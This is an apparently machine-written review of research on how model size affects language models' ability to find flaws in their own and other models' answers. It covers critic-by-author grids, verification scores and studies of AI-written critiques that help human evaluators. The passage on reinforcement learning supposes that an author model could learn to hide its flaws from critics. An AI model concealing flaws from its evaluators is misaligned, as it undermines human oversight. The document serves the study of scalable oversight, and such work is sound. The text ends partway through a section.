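# How model scale affects finding flaws in one's own outputs versus other models' outputs

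## What is compared and how it is scored

People use large language models to check answers, code and summaries for mistakes. The model checking the work may be the one that produced it or a different one. Researchers disagree about how these two kinds of checking change as models get larger, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they compare and how they score it.

In one problem from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions, a one-way ticket costs $2 and a 30-day pass costs $50. The task is to find how many rides a traveller must take in a month for the pass to be strictly cheaper per ride. PaLM-2-L, the large version of a Google model from 2023, answered 25. The right answer is 26, because both options cost $50 at 25 rides. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses the problem and this wrong answer as one of the worked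 examples that show a model how to check an answer.

Suppose someone gives the question and answer back to PaLM-2-L and asks whether the answer is correct. The model may repeat the division, get 25 again and accept the answer, or it may take account of the word "strictly" this time and reject it. If a second model rejects the same answer, it may have succeeded because it is larger, because it learned from different data, or because its reasoning happened to go differently on this attempt. A single answer isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, so researchers collect hundreds or thousands of answers and vary both which model writes them and which model checks them.

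### Authors, critics and what a critic does

The *author* is the model or person that wrote the answer, and the *critic* is the model that looks for flaws in it. Papers also call the author the generator, solver or policy, and the critic the verifier. In *self-critique* the author and the critic are the same model. In *cross-critique* the answer comes from a different model or from a person. Self-critique usually happens in a fresh prompt that does not reveal who wrote the answer. For example, Luo and colleagues' prompt told the critic to act as a school teacher reviewing a student's work, whichever model had written the answer.

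A *model family* is a developer's line of models in several sizes, trained in similar ways. A critic from the same family as the model that wrote the output is a different model, but a closely related one. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, therefore split cross-critique into checks within a family and checks across families. They also put a base model, which has only learned to continue text, in a different family from its further trained version, because the two often behave very differently.

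Studies measure *scale* differently. Lu and colleagues order models by their number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. Luo and colleagues use size labels from XXS to L for PaLM-2 because Google did not publish its parameter counts. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the amount of computation spent on initial training. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) compares five OpenAI models with different training histories, so it orders them by fine-tuning loss, the prediction error that remains after training on the task itself. A lower loss counts as a larger scale.

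Finding a flaw can also mean several things. For the travel pass, a critic might only mark 25 as incorrect, or it might also explain that the costs are equal at 25 rides and that "strictly cheaper" requires one more, or it might go on to give the correct answer, 26. Saunders and colleagues train and test these as separate tasks: judging whether an answer has a flaw, writing a critique that names the flaw, and refining the answer using the critique. In one of their examples, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, the critique points out that the setting is a video game, and the refined summary adds that the game is Minecraft.

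Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the next. A critic can reject the 25 because of an imagined error in the division and still be scored as correct. Luo and colleagues ask every critic for an analysis but score only the final verdict, on the grounds that good intermediate reasoning and good final answers tend to go together. Saunders and colleagues had people judge whether the written critique was helpful, which is a more demanding test, so their results are not directly comparable to verdict accuracy.

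### The critic-by-author grid

To compare self-critique with cross-critique, researchers fill in a grid in which each cell holds one critic's score on one model's answers. Luo and colleagues used five sizes of PaLM-2 both to write answers and to critique them, which gives 25 cells. In the five cells on the diagonal, each model checks its own answers. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used 15 models in both roles, which gives 225 cells.

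The figures in the following grid are made up to show how easy it is to misread such a grid. Each figure is the percentage of an author's wrong answers that the critic rejects.

| | Small critic | Medium critic | Large critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small author | **40** | 60 | 80 |
| Medium author | 30 | **50** | 70 |
| Large author | 20 | 40 | **60** |

Every number in the table comes from two rules, with no separate adjustment for models that check their own outputs. Each step up in critic size adds 20 points because larger critics are more capable. Each step up in author size subtracts 10 because stronger authors leave subtler flaws. Song and colleagues found effects in the same directions when they changed one role at a time.

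The diagonal rises from 40 to 50 to 60, so larger models find more of their own errors. But each step along it changes both the critic and the author, and the rise of 10 combines a gain of 20 from the larger critic with a loss of 10 from the larger author. The rise cannot show how self-critique compares with cross-critique, because it occurs even though whether a model wrote the answer itself makes no difference in this grid.

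Averaging each critic's scores on the other authors does not help either. The small critic rejects 40% of its own wrong answers and on average 25% of the others'. The medium critic rejects 50% of both, and the large critic rejects 60% of its own and 75% of the others'. This pattern comes entirely from the difficulty of the answers, but someone who saw only the averages would conclude that small models are better at finding their own flaws, that large models are better at finding other models' flaws, and that the difference shifts steadily with scale. The bottom row gives a different impression, because the large model is the best of the three critics at finding flaws in its own answers, even though it finds fewer flaws in them than in the other models' answers.

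Testing for a special weakness in self-critique requires predicting a diagonal cell from the cells off the diagonal. The medium critic rejects 40% of the large author's wrong answers. On the small author's wrong answers, the large critic's rejection rate is 20 points higher than the medium critic's. If only general ability and difficulty matter, the large critic should therefore reject about 60% of its own wrong answers. If an experiment found 52%, the missing 8 points would be a weakness specific to its own answers. Shortfalls of 0, 5 and 8 points at the three sizes would give diagonal scores of 40, 45 and 52, so the scores would rise with size even though the disadvantage of self-critique grows.

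*Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, makes this correction with a regression. Six models each judged all 20,394 wrong answers that the six had written, without being told which model wrote them. The regression estimates how lenient each critic is in general and how readily critics accept each author's errors. A separate term for each critic, the self effect, estimates how its leniency changes when it judges its own answers. By this estimate, all six critics were more lenient towards their own answers.

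### Scores for a verdict

Where questions have known answers, three numbers describe most of what happens when a critic accepts or rejects. Let *p* be the author's accuracy without any check. Let *t* be the share of right answers that the critic accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. This *f* is the *false acceptance rate*. Papers usually call it the false positive rate, and Zhou and colleagues report its complement, the share of wrong answers rejected. The other scores follow:

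- Verdict accuracy = *p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*)
- Precision = (*p* × *t*) / (*p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)
- Verifier gain = precision − *p*

Verdict accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. Precision is the share of *accepted* answers that are correct, which is what matters to a user who sees only those answers. Verifier gain, introduced by Lu and colleagues, is how much the check changes the accuracy of the answers that user sees. It assumes that the author keeps producing new answers to a question until the critic accepts one. With unlimited attempts, they argue, the accuracy of the accepted answers approaches the precision. Strictly, this requires questions of similar difficulty, because on a question that the author always gets wrong, the procedure continues until the critic accepts a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues score each question separately. They draw 64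 answers to each one, compute the share of correct answers among those the critic accepts, and average the shares over the questions.

An invented example shows why the choice of score matters. A smaller and a larger model each answer 400 questions and check their own answers. The smaller model is right 60% of the time, and it accepts 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The larger model is right 85% of the time, and it accepts 95% of its right answers and 75% of its wrong ones.

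| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 216 of 240 | 323 of 340 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 96 of 160 | 45 of 60 |
| Verdict accuracy | 70.0% | 84.5% |
| Precision | 69.2% | 87.8% |
| Verifier gain | 9.2 points | 2.8 points |

The larger model has much higher verdict accuracy than the smaller one when checking its own work, mainly because it has more right answers to accept. Its check adds less than a third as much as the smaller model's. A critic that accepted all of the larger model's answers would score 85%, half a point more than the real critic, but would catch no errors.

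Rearranging the formula shows where the gain went:

Gain = *p* × (1 − *p*) × (*t* − *f*) / (*p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

A check helps only if the critic accepts right answers more often than wrong ones (*t* > *f*). The factor (1 − *p*) shrinks as the author improves, because there are fewer errors to catch. In the example, the larger model would have gained 5.0 points if it had accepted 60% of its wrong answers, as the smaller model did. The drop from 9.2 to 5.0 therefore comes mostly from the larger model making fewer errors, and the further drop to 2.8 comes from it accepting a larger share of them.

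Researchers commonly correct for the author's accuracy by giving right and wrong answers equal weight or by dividing the gain by the room for improvement. Luo and colleagues use the first method by building test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and Zhou and colleagues do so by reporting balanced accuracy, the average of *t* and 1 − *f*. In the example, balanced accuracy falls from 65% to 60%. Song and colleagues use the second method, computing a relative gain for each question, because an author with 99% accuracy can gain at most one percentage point, however good the critic. In a simple pooled version, the smaller model's check achieves 23% of the possible improvement and the larger model's achieves 18%. Relative gain can also rise while absolute gain falls, so a claim that self-checking "improves with scale" is incomplete without the name of the score.

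A false acceptance rate also depends on the pair of models, because the same critic can accept few of one author's errors and many of another's. The grid therefore needs a cell for every pair. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a theoretical paper on passing answers through several checks in a row, concludes that measuring how often errors will get through requires testing the critic on errors from the author it will check. Errors planted by hand or taken from another model may be much easier to detect.

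### Three questions about "the gap"

Studies that report a gap between self-critique and something else may be answering any of three questions.

*Does a model miss more flaws in its own answers than in other authors' answers?* This question is about naturally occurring errors. A full grid of critics and authors can answer it if the analysis accounts for how hard each author's errors are to find. A positive result would not show why the model misses more of its own flaws. It may lack the knowledge to spot them, or it may repeat the reasoning that produced them.

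*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether a model treats the same error differently when it appears to be its own. Tsui places an error, such as the statement that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and keeps the rest of the text the same. If a model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, the failure can't be due to a lack of knowledge. The grids described above can't measure this effect because they mostly hide who wrote each answer. However, because Tsui's errors are planted, they can't show how hard a model's natural mistakes are to find.

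*Is a model better at checking answers than at producing them?* Saunders and colleagues address this question by comparing how well models answer, judge and critique. Song and colleagues measure a "generation-verification gap". When the critic simply filters answers, this gap is the accuracy of the answers it keeps minus the accuracy of all the answers, which is the same idea as verifier gain. Testing this question doesn't require answers from a second author. In the worked example, which is a test of this kind, the gap narrowed from 9.2 points to 2.8. Neither model checked anyone else's answers and no answer's label changed, so the figures don't address the other two questions.

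## Why larger models might check themselves better or worse

A larger model is usually better at finding flaws, but when it checks its own work, the work is also better. Before reporting any results, Saunders and colleagues gave arguments for and against expecting self-critique to find flaws. A model that understood the flaws in its answer might have avoided them, which suggests that self-critique should find little. But recognising an error is often easier than avoiding it, so a model may be able to find flaws that it could not avoid.

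### When checking is easier than answering

Saunders and colleagues support the optimistic argument with a comparison to P and NP, two classes of problems in computer science. A computer can solve any problem in P in a time that grows only moderately (polynomially) with the problem's size. For problems in NP, it can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most computer scientists think, but nobody has proved, that some problems in NP are outside P, and so have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find.

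One such problem is 3-SAT, which Saunders and colleagues used as a training task. A formula consists of clauses with three conditions each, and the task is to set every variable to true or false so that at least one condition holds in each clause. One of their examples has nine variables, which allows 512 settings. The answer sets *g* to true and both *f* and *a* to false. A critic can show that this is wrong with just the clause "not *g*, or *f*, or *a*", in which no condition holds, without knowing a correct setting. Sudoku is similar, because one repeated digit in a row is enough to reject a completed grid, however hard the puzzle was to solve.

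If all checking worked like this, self-critique should improve with scale. A stronger model might leave one clause unsatisfied where a weaker one leaves five, so the critic would have to read more clauses before finding a flaw, but each clause would be no harder to check. A model that checks each clause reliably could find nearly all its own errors while still struggling to find solutions.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, doubt that checking a solution is easier for language models than producing one. A short program can check a graph colouring, in which connected points must have different colours, by looking at each connection once. A language model benefits from this only if it carries out such a procedure. They argue that, to the extent that the model retrieves something similar from its training text, the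 complexity of the problem should be irrelevant. When they let GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, check and revise its own solutions, the results got worse in almost all their tasks, largely because it rejected many correct solutions.

Song and colleagues suggest a similar reason why only the largest models in their study gained from checking small Sudoku puzzles. Checking a grid still takes some reasoning, and most models had probably seen checks of mathematics in training but not checks of Sudoku. If so, small models cannot use the theoretical advantage of checking, and self-critique could improve quite suddenly once a model is large enough.

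Many answers also contain nothing that is quick to check. When a model answers "25 rides" to the travel-pass problem, a critic has to follow or repeat the calculation, which takes much the same skill as solving the problem. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation is not always easier than generation. They give the example of a question about how to solve climate change. Judging the answer may raise complex economic questions, and judging the answers to those may require predicting the effects of climate change. Luo and colleagues found that models were worse at judging answers to questions they were uncertain about, as one would expect if answering and judging use the same skills.

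### When checking needs the same knowledge

A language model can write something that it would reject on a second reading, because it produces an answer piece by piece, usually with some randomness in the choice of each piece, while a critic has the whole answer to read. Luo and colleagues overlook this when they make a strong form of the pessimistic argument, that a model aware of a flaw would logically not have produced it.

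The argument is stronger for errors that come from missing knowledge. Saunders and colleagues trained each model to answer and to critique at the same time, so they expected the critic to "know" about any mistake that the author "knew" about. By the same reasoning, the critic lacks whatever knowledge the author lacks. If a model never learned the date of a treaty, rereading its wrong date will not supply the right one. For this reason, Song and colleagues expected checking to add little on trivia questions, and they found almost no gain.

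Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, show that models can recognise a fact without being able to recall it. They invented 150 facts, including that something called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They then trained eight open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families, on sentences stating these facts. After each training pass, they asked the models to name the answer and, separately, to judge whether a proposed answer was correct. In every family, the models learned to judge answers before they learned to name them. Further training usually closed this gap, and it did so faster in the larger models.

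Real facts showed a similar pattern. For basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the right score only half the time, but it accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. This does not show that a model can catch its own factual errors, because the researchers made the wrong scores by altering the right ones. A model's own wrong answer was plausible enough for the model to write, so it is probably harder for that model to reject. Davidson and colleagues themselves note that "London" is harder to reject than "Banana" as the capital of France.

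Their results do not give a simple prediction for scale either. In the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families, the smaller versions had a wider gap between recognition and recall. But if a larger model learns facts from less exposure, it will recall some facts that a smaller model only recognises, and recognise some rarer facts that the smaller model cannot. Whether checking helps the larger model more then depends on how rare the facts are.

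### Three effects that can create a gap

These arguments are about how well a model checks answers compared with how well it produces them. Three more effects matter when comparing self-critique with cross-critique. They have no standard names, so the labels here are this report's own.

In the *difficulty effect*, stronger authors leave subtler flaws, which are harder for every critic to find, so self-critique is at no special disadvantage. The made-up grid in the previous section has this pattern built in. To test for the effect, one can check whether critics from unrelated families also miss more of a stronger author's errors.

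The *shared-error effect* occurs when a critic misses a flaw because it shares the author's false belief or way of reasoning. This should lower a model's score on its own answers below what the rest of the grid predicts, even if nobody tells the critic who wrote them. Critics closely related to the author should show a smaller shortfall. A more direct test would give a critic several wrong answers to the same question, including its own. If it accepts its own wrong answer but rejects others that are equally plausible, the difficulty of the question cannot explain the difference.

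The *attribution effect* is a change in how a critic treats a text when the text is presented as its own. Tsui's test with planted errors separates this effect from shared errors. A grid that hides who wrote each answer separates them less reliably, because a model might still recognise its own style. If it does, the attribution effect could cause part of a shortfall that seems to come from shared errors.

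### An example with slips and false beliefs

The shared-error effect alone can widen the gap with scale, even when the larger model is a better critic. Suppose models make two kinds of error. A *slip* is a chance mistake, such as a miscopied digit, which the model might not repeat on another attempt. A *false belief* is a wrong fact or rule that the model uses every time, both when it answers and when it checks.

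Suppose that in 100 answers, a small model makes 30 slips and 10 errors from false beliefs. When it checks its own work, it catches 60% of the slips and none of the errors from false beliefs. A larger model makes 5 errors of each kind and catches 80% of its slips. Each model then checks the work of another model with the same accuracy and mix of errors, which shares half its false beliefs. The checking model misses every error that comes from a shared false belief, but catches errors from the other model's remaining false beliefs as often as it catches slips.

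| | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Own errors caught | 18 of 40 (45%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Other model's errors caught | 21 of 40 (52.5%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Gap | 7.5 points | 20 points |

The larger model is better at catching slips, yet it catches a smaller share of its own errors because false beliefs cause half of them, compared with a quarter of the small model's. It still leaves only 6 errors undetected, while the small model leaves 22. The difficulty effect does not contribute to this result. A critic that shared none of the author's beliefs would catch 60% of the errors with the small model's skill and 80% with the larger model's.

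A formula shows what drives the gap. Let *c* be the share of slips that the critic catches, *b* the share of the author's errors that come from false beliefs, and *s* the share of those beliefs that the critic also holds:

- Share caught in self-critique = *c* × (1 − *b*)
- Share caught in cross-critique = *c* × (1 − *b* × *s*)
- Gap = *c* × *b* × (1 − *s*)

If only the critic improved, with *c* rising from 60% to 80%, the gap would grow from 7.5 to 10 points, because the extra skill helps the critic catch errors caused by the other author's false beliefs but not those caused by its own. The change in the mix of errors then doubles the gap to 20 points.

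Under other assumptions about the larger model, its gap is narrower than the small model's 7.5 points. Each row below changes only one assumption in the example.

| Assumption about the larger model | Own errors caught | Other model's errors caught | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| 9 slips and 1 error from a false belief | 72% | 76% | 4 points |
| The two models share 90% of their false beliefs | 40% | 44% | 4 points |
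| It catches 60% of errors from beliefs it holds | 70% | 75% | 5 points |

When scale removes false beliefs faster than slips, self-critique becomes nearly as good as cross-critique. The gap narrows by the same amount when the two models share most of their false beliefs, but only because the critic finds the other model's errors harder to detect. A narrower gap therefore doesn't always mean that self-critique has improved. Later sections cover the evidence on whether larger models make more similar errors. The last row covers tasks where a check can expose a false belief, such as Sudoku, where a model may misapply a rule but still notice a repeated digit.

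The example also assumes that a critic readily catches false beliefs that it doesn't share. But when Davidson and colleagues changed the answer to an invented fact and continued training on the new version, the models gave the new answer and still accepted the old one. Such a model would accept another author's outdated answer even though it no longer gives that answer itself. These errors make cross-critique worse and could even reverse the gap.

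*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) offers some evidence on whether the mix of errors changes as the example supposes. It proposes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, which resist self-correction. On a set of harder GSM8K problems, DeepSeek-Chat was right 94% of the time and corrected 5 of its 30 errors (17%), while GPT-3.5-Turbo was right 66% of the time and corrected 45 of 168 (27%). Misread problems and faulty logic made up 77% of DeepSeek's errors but only 38% of GPT-3.5's, which were mostly calculation mistakes. This support is weak because the study covers only three models, all from different developers, the confidence intervals for the correction rates overlap, and the models classified their own errors. Error detection also did not consistently rise or fall with accuracy. GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its errors, DeepSeek 57%, and Claude 3 Haiku, which was right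 70% of the time, only 10%.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured something closer to the example's distinction between false beliefs and slips. They put each question to a model at least 30 times and divided its error into bias, the part that remains in its average answer, and variance, the scatter between attempts. Averaging many attempts reduced the variance but left the bias unchanged. False beliefs should appear mainly as bias and slips as variance, although the match is imperfect. For example, a model that doesn't know a date and guesses a different one each time has high variance, but that doesn't make it any more able to catch the error when it reviews the answer.

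In Qwen3, a family of open models tested at sizes up to 32 billion parameters, variance made up a smaller share of the error on easy questions as the models grew. On the hardest questions its share tended to rise, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained models of increasing size to imitate a step-by-step procedure for minimising a mathematical function, and bias fell much faster than variance as size increased. If bias corresponds to false beliefs and variance to slips, and nothing else changes, the disadvantage of self-critique would grow with scale on easy questions and shrink on the hardest, so theory alone does not predict a single direction even within one family of models.

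## Human ratings of models' critiques of their own summaries

In June 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI published the first study of how self-critique changes with scale. They asked people to rate critiques that models had written of their own summaries. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even though their summaries were harder to criticise.

### How the models learned to critique

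Each task was to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story or the measures against the coronavirus reported in a news article. OpenAI's contractors wrote over 6,000 questions and summaries for more than 2,000 passages, which came from short stories, Wikipedia and web articles. A few questions were about something the passage did not mention, and the right response was to give no answer.

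The researchers collected the training data in rounds. A first model learned to summarise from the contractors' examples. The contractors then wrote critiques of model-written summaries, naming one flaw per critique. Models trained on these critiques began writing their own. In the last round, the contractors judged whether model-written critiques were valid and helpful. The final training data for summaries included about 15,000 critiques and 42,000 judgements of critiques.

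Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned five pretrained models on all these tasks together, so each model could both write summaries and critique them. To test self-critique, they had each model write a summary and then critique it, and the contractors rated the critique as helpful or not. The model had to write a critique even if the summary was perfect.

Contractors sometimes counted a critique as helpful even when the flaw it identified was minor. One summary said that a woman called Noël Oakeshott had four children, and a contractor accepted the complaint that it left out their names. Another contractor accepted the correction of "principals" to "principles". The judgements could also be inconsistent. For a summary of a story about a world with an eighth day, the critique "could mention the Transitioners" counted as helpful, but "should mention the Transitioners" did not. When contractors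 ranked critiques by helpfulness, they agreed with each other about 75% of the time.

### Fewer flaws and more helpful critiques

The contractors found nothing to criticise in over 30% of the strongest models' summaries, compared with fewer than 15% of the weakest models', so the strongest models had fewer flaws to find in their own work. The share of self-critiques that contractors rated as helpful still rose with scale, both across all summaries and across only those in which the contractors had found a flaw themselves.

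The rise among all summaries was harder to achieve, because the share of summaries with a flaw that contractors could find fell from more than 85% to less than 70%. If a critique can be helpful only when the summary has such a flaw, the models' success rate on flawed summaries must have grown by more than a fifth for the overall share of helpful critiques to rise.

In *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), OpenAI described the result as showing that scale improves critique writing more than summary writing. This compares critiquing with summarizing, not critiques of a model's own outputs with critiques of other models' outputs.

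The result also depends on how many flaws the contractors could see. In a separate experiment with longer passages, contractors working alone criticised 54% of the best model's summaries. When they could read the model's critiques first, they criticised 78%. Some of the extra complaints were trivial, but contractors working alone had clearly also missed real flaws. If people miss the flaws of stronger models more easily, the rise from 15% to 30% partly reflects the contractors' failure to notice flaws. Counting only summaries in which a contractor had found a flaw would then leave out many of the subtlest flaws and make strong models look better at self-critique than they are.

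### The critic-by-author grid

Saunders and colleagues also had models of different scales critique each other's summaries. For each pair of models, they measured the share of the writer's flawed summaries for which the critic wrote a helpful critique. Larger critics were helpful more often for a given writer, but summaries by larger models were harder for a given critic to critique, even among those in which contractors had found a flaw.

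The grid is therefore evidence for the difficulty effect. Self-critique still improved along the diagonal, because the gain from a larger critic was greater than the loss from a larger author. The made-up grid at the start of this report has the same pattern.

Saunders and colleagues do not report a further penalty on the diagonal for checking one's own work, but they also do not report the test described earlier, which predicts the diagonal from the rest of the grid. Without that test, the rising diagonal is compatible with no penalty, a constant penalty or one that changes with scale.

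Even such a test might miss a weakness that all the models share. They learned to critique from the same contractors, so if the contractors rarely complained about some kind of flaw, every critic would tend to overlook it. This would lower scores across the whole grid, not just on the diagonal. A small penalty on summaries also would not rule out a large one on trivia questions. A critic can check most facts in a summary against the passage, so false beliefs should do less damage there than when a model answers from memory.

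The training data contained more critiques of larger models' summaries than of smaller models', which could also have affected the diagonal. Saunders and colleagues believe the effect was minimal. If the imbalance did matter, it probably made flaws in larger models' summaries easier to find and the diagonal steeper. It cannot easily explain why larger critics did better than smaller ones on the same summaries, since all five models were trained on the same data.

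### Telling that a summary is poor and saying why

A model may sense that a summary is poor without being able to name the flaw. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues compared three ways of getting a summary from the same model:

- The generator method takes a single summary.
- The discriminator method takes two summaries and keeps the one that the model considers less likely to have a flaw.
- The critique method takes two summaries and has the model criticise both. A person judges the critiques, and the summary with the less severe valid criticism wins.

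One measure was how often people preferred the resulting summary to an ordinary one from the same model. The generator method scores 50% by definition. Perfect selection from two summaries scores only 75%, because half the time the selected summary is the ordinary one, which counts as a tie.

Verdict accuracy depends on how often the author is wrong. Asking a model to choose between two answers to the same question avoids this problem and gives the model no credit for merely recognising that the question is hard.

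Both selection methods beat the generator method, and their advantage may have grown slightly with scale. The discriminator method beat the critique method by a roughly constant margin at every scale. Larger models were better at recognising poor summaries and at explaining what was wrong with them, but the gap between the two abilities did not close. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not express in critiques.

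They repeated the comparison on four synthetic tasks, in which a program could check both answers and critiques. The results varied:

| Task | What the critique has to name | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Any flaw that a person accepts | Discriminator |
| 3-SAT (the logic puzzle described earlier) | A clause that the answer does not satisfy | Discriminator |
| Adding two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Critique |
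| Putting words in alphabetical order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbouring words in the wrong order | Critique |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | A question with a wrong answer, and the right answer | Critique |

As models grew, the discriminator's score relative to the critique method's may have fallen on most of the synthetic tasks, but it rose on RACE.

The critique method can do better than the discriminator method because it gets outside help. A model that can't tell whether a sum is right can name the digit it rates most likely to be wrong, and a program will dismiss the critique if that digit is correct. The discriminator method relies on the model's own judgement. On summaries, the critique method had similar help from a person but still did worse.

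That doesn't prove the models had detected specific flaws and failed to mention them. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might associate a contractor's writing style with summaries that tend to draw more criticism, and so predict that a summary is poor without having found anything wrong with it.

Commenters on an online forum suggested that if a slightly larger model can explain flaws that a smaller one only detects, the smaller model may just need a better method, such as writing many critiques and keeping the best, or going through the summary step by step with quotations. Saunders and colleagues had already tried picking the best of eight critiques by the model's own rating, which improved the results. Letting a person see all eight improved them further, but neither approach matched the discriminator method. They did not test step-by-step prompting, so the gap may partly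 reflect how they asked for critiques.

Later work on code suggests that a model can also detect flaws that its verdict doesn't reflect. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained some models to judge whether someone had inserted a bug into a program and others to write critiques. In the 10% of cases where the largest judging model was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

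Saunders and colleagues also had models write up to eight summaries and used critiques, again with human judgements, to choose the best one. The improvement over a single summary did not appear to grow with scale, and choosing from eight may have worked less well than choosing from four. When the models chose by their own verdicts, the improvement did seem to grow slightly with scale. Larger models could more often say something helpful about a summary, but their critiques were not clearly a better guide to which summary was best.

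### Rewriting a summary after criticising it

Saunders and colleagues then had each model rewrite its summary using its own critique. The model kept the rewrite only if it judged the rewrite less likely than the original to have a flaw. People clearly preferred the larger models' results to the original summaries, but the procedure had little or no effect for small models. When the researchers removed the option of keeping the original, small models' rewrites were exceptionally bad. One possible reason is that all the training examples for rewriting used critiques written by people, so the models had little practice at ignoring a bad critique.

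Critiques explain only part of the improvement in larger models' summaries, since these models also improved their summaries when asked to rewrite them without a critique. Rewriting with a critique seemed to work better than rewriting without one only when the model first wrote several critiques and picked the one it rated most helpful. Picking the best of eight rewrites made without a critique was at least competitive with this method and possibly better. Picking the best of eight new summaries, which takes roughly as much computation as choosing among eight critiques, was also competitive.

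Larger models may therefore have done better because they were better at writing critiques, rewriting summaries, or deciding which version to keep. Each model worked only with its own critiques and summaries, so the experiment can't show whether another model's critiques would have helped more.

### Helping people find flaws in human-written summaries

The same researchers tested whether critiques help people find flaws. Some summaries were written by their best model, some by contractors doing their best, and some by the same contractors deliberately including an important flaw that was hard to spot. Other contractors then looked for flaws, either alone or with eight critiques from the best model. The critiques helped them find about 50% more flaws, with increases for all three kinds of summary.

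For each misleading summary, the writer had recorded the intended flaw. Contractors found it 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it, with an uncertainty of about 5 points on each figure. The writers considered 71% of the criticisms made with help valid, compared with 73% of those made without it, so the extra criticisms did not come just from contractors accepting whatever the model suggested.

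Only the best model provided critiques, so this experiment does not measure the effect of scale. The model's critiques were useful on both its own summaries and human-written ones. The experiment cannot show which kind it was better at criticising, because the two kinds of summary differed in how many flaws they had and how well hidden those flaws were.

One of the published examples, chosen at random, comes from a story in which soldiers take away the father of a girl called Yafa. The misleading summary said they took her mother, and the model's critique corrected this. The model's own summary said Yafa was afraid the soldiers would take her candy. The contractor found only one of the model's eight critiques of this summary useful, and that critique just said the answer was incorrect. But in another example, about prosecutors' duties in Azerbaijan, the model named specific duties that its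 own summary had left out. There are too few of these examples to reveal a pattern.

### Limits of the trend and later studies

Saunders and colleagues wrote that they had "no strong reason" to think self-critique must improve with scale. Their evidence comes from five models with different pretraining data, which may explain some of the apparent effect of scale. The task was also easy for people, who needed at most about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. On harder material, contractors would be less able to tell a helpful critique from a plausible but mistaken one.

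The synthetic tasks avoid this problem because a program does the scoring. When the researchers counted only wrong answers, self-critique generally improved with scale on these tasks too, but less consistently than on summaries, even though the training should have favoured self-critique. On the synthetic tasks, each model had practised on answers from an earlier version of itself at the same size, whereas all the models had practised on the same set of summaries.

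The models also learned only by imitating examples. Saunders and colleagues did not know whether the trend would hold if both the author and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. An author model rewarded when people find no fault could learn to hide its flaws faster than the critic learns to find them. Today's reasoning models get much more reinforcement learning, and a later section covers its effect on checking.

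No later study with human ratings seems to have repeated the full comparison, which varied the size of both the model that wrote the output and the model that critiqued it. Luo and colleagues varied both a year later, but they scored the critics' verdicts against known answers.

In the closest human-rated study, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, varied only the size of the critic. They trained critics from the GPT-4 family with different amounts of pretraining computation. The critics reviewed code that ChatGPT had written and contractors had edited to add subtle bugs. Contractors judged whether each critique identified the known bug. Larger critics missed fewer bugs, but training specifically for critique helped far more than a modest increase in size. By a rough extrapolation, ordinary ChatGPT models would need about 30 times as much pretraining computation to match a critic trained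 for the task.

This supports the finding that larger critics are better, but not the finding that self-critique improves when the model writing the output gets stronger too. People inserted the bugs, and often kept only those that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to spot than a sample of ChatGPT's natural bugs that contractors had caught. One version of the critic also did relatively worse on the natural bugs, because it had learned not to report kinds of error that were rare among the inserted ones.

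A smaller experiment by McAleese and colleagues came closer to self-critique. They had ChatGPT attempt difficult programming problems many times and collected pairs of solutions, one that passed the tests and one that failed. A critic of about GPT-4's size reviewed both, and contractors used its critiques to decide which solution was correct. The critiques did not significantly improve the contractors' choices. McAleese and colleagues suspected that the comparison was uneven, because ChatGPT had made many attempts to produce each pair while the critic wrote only one critique of each solution.

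## Critics and authors of different sizes on questions with known answers

When questions have known answers, researchers can score thousands of verdicts without asking people to rate critiques. In October 2023, Luo and colleagues at Google used this method to compare critics and authors of different sizes on mathematics, code and common misconceptions. Larger models were better at judging their own mathematics. On misconceptions, models of every size judged their own answers with about chance accuracy.

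### Five sizes of PaLM-2

The mathematics questions came from GSM8K and the code questions from HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with unit tests, which are short programs that check whether the code works. The multiple-choice questions came from TruthfulQA, and people often get them wrong because of a popular misconception. The PaLM-2 models were base models, with no training in following instructions, so each prompt included worked examples of critiques.

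Each model answered every question 64 times, or 100 times for code. Luo and colleagues then selected wrong answers that were likely to fool a critic. For mathematics and misconceptions, they took the most common wrong answer to each question and favoured longer explanations. For code, they took programs that failed at least one test but passed as many others as possible. They also removed questions that were too easy or too hard for the model. They paired right answers with wrong ones, so guessing would score about 50%.

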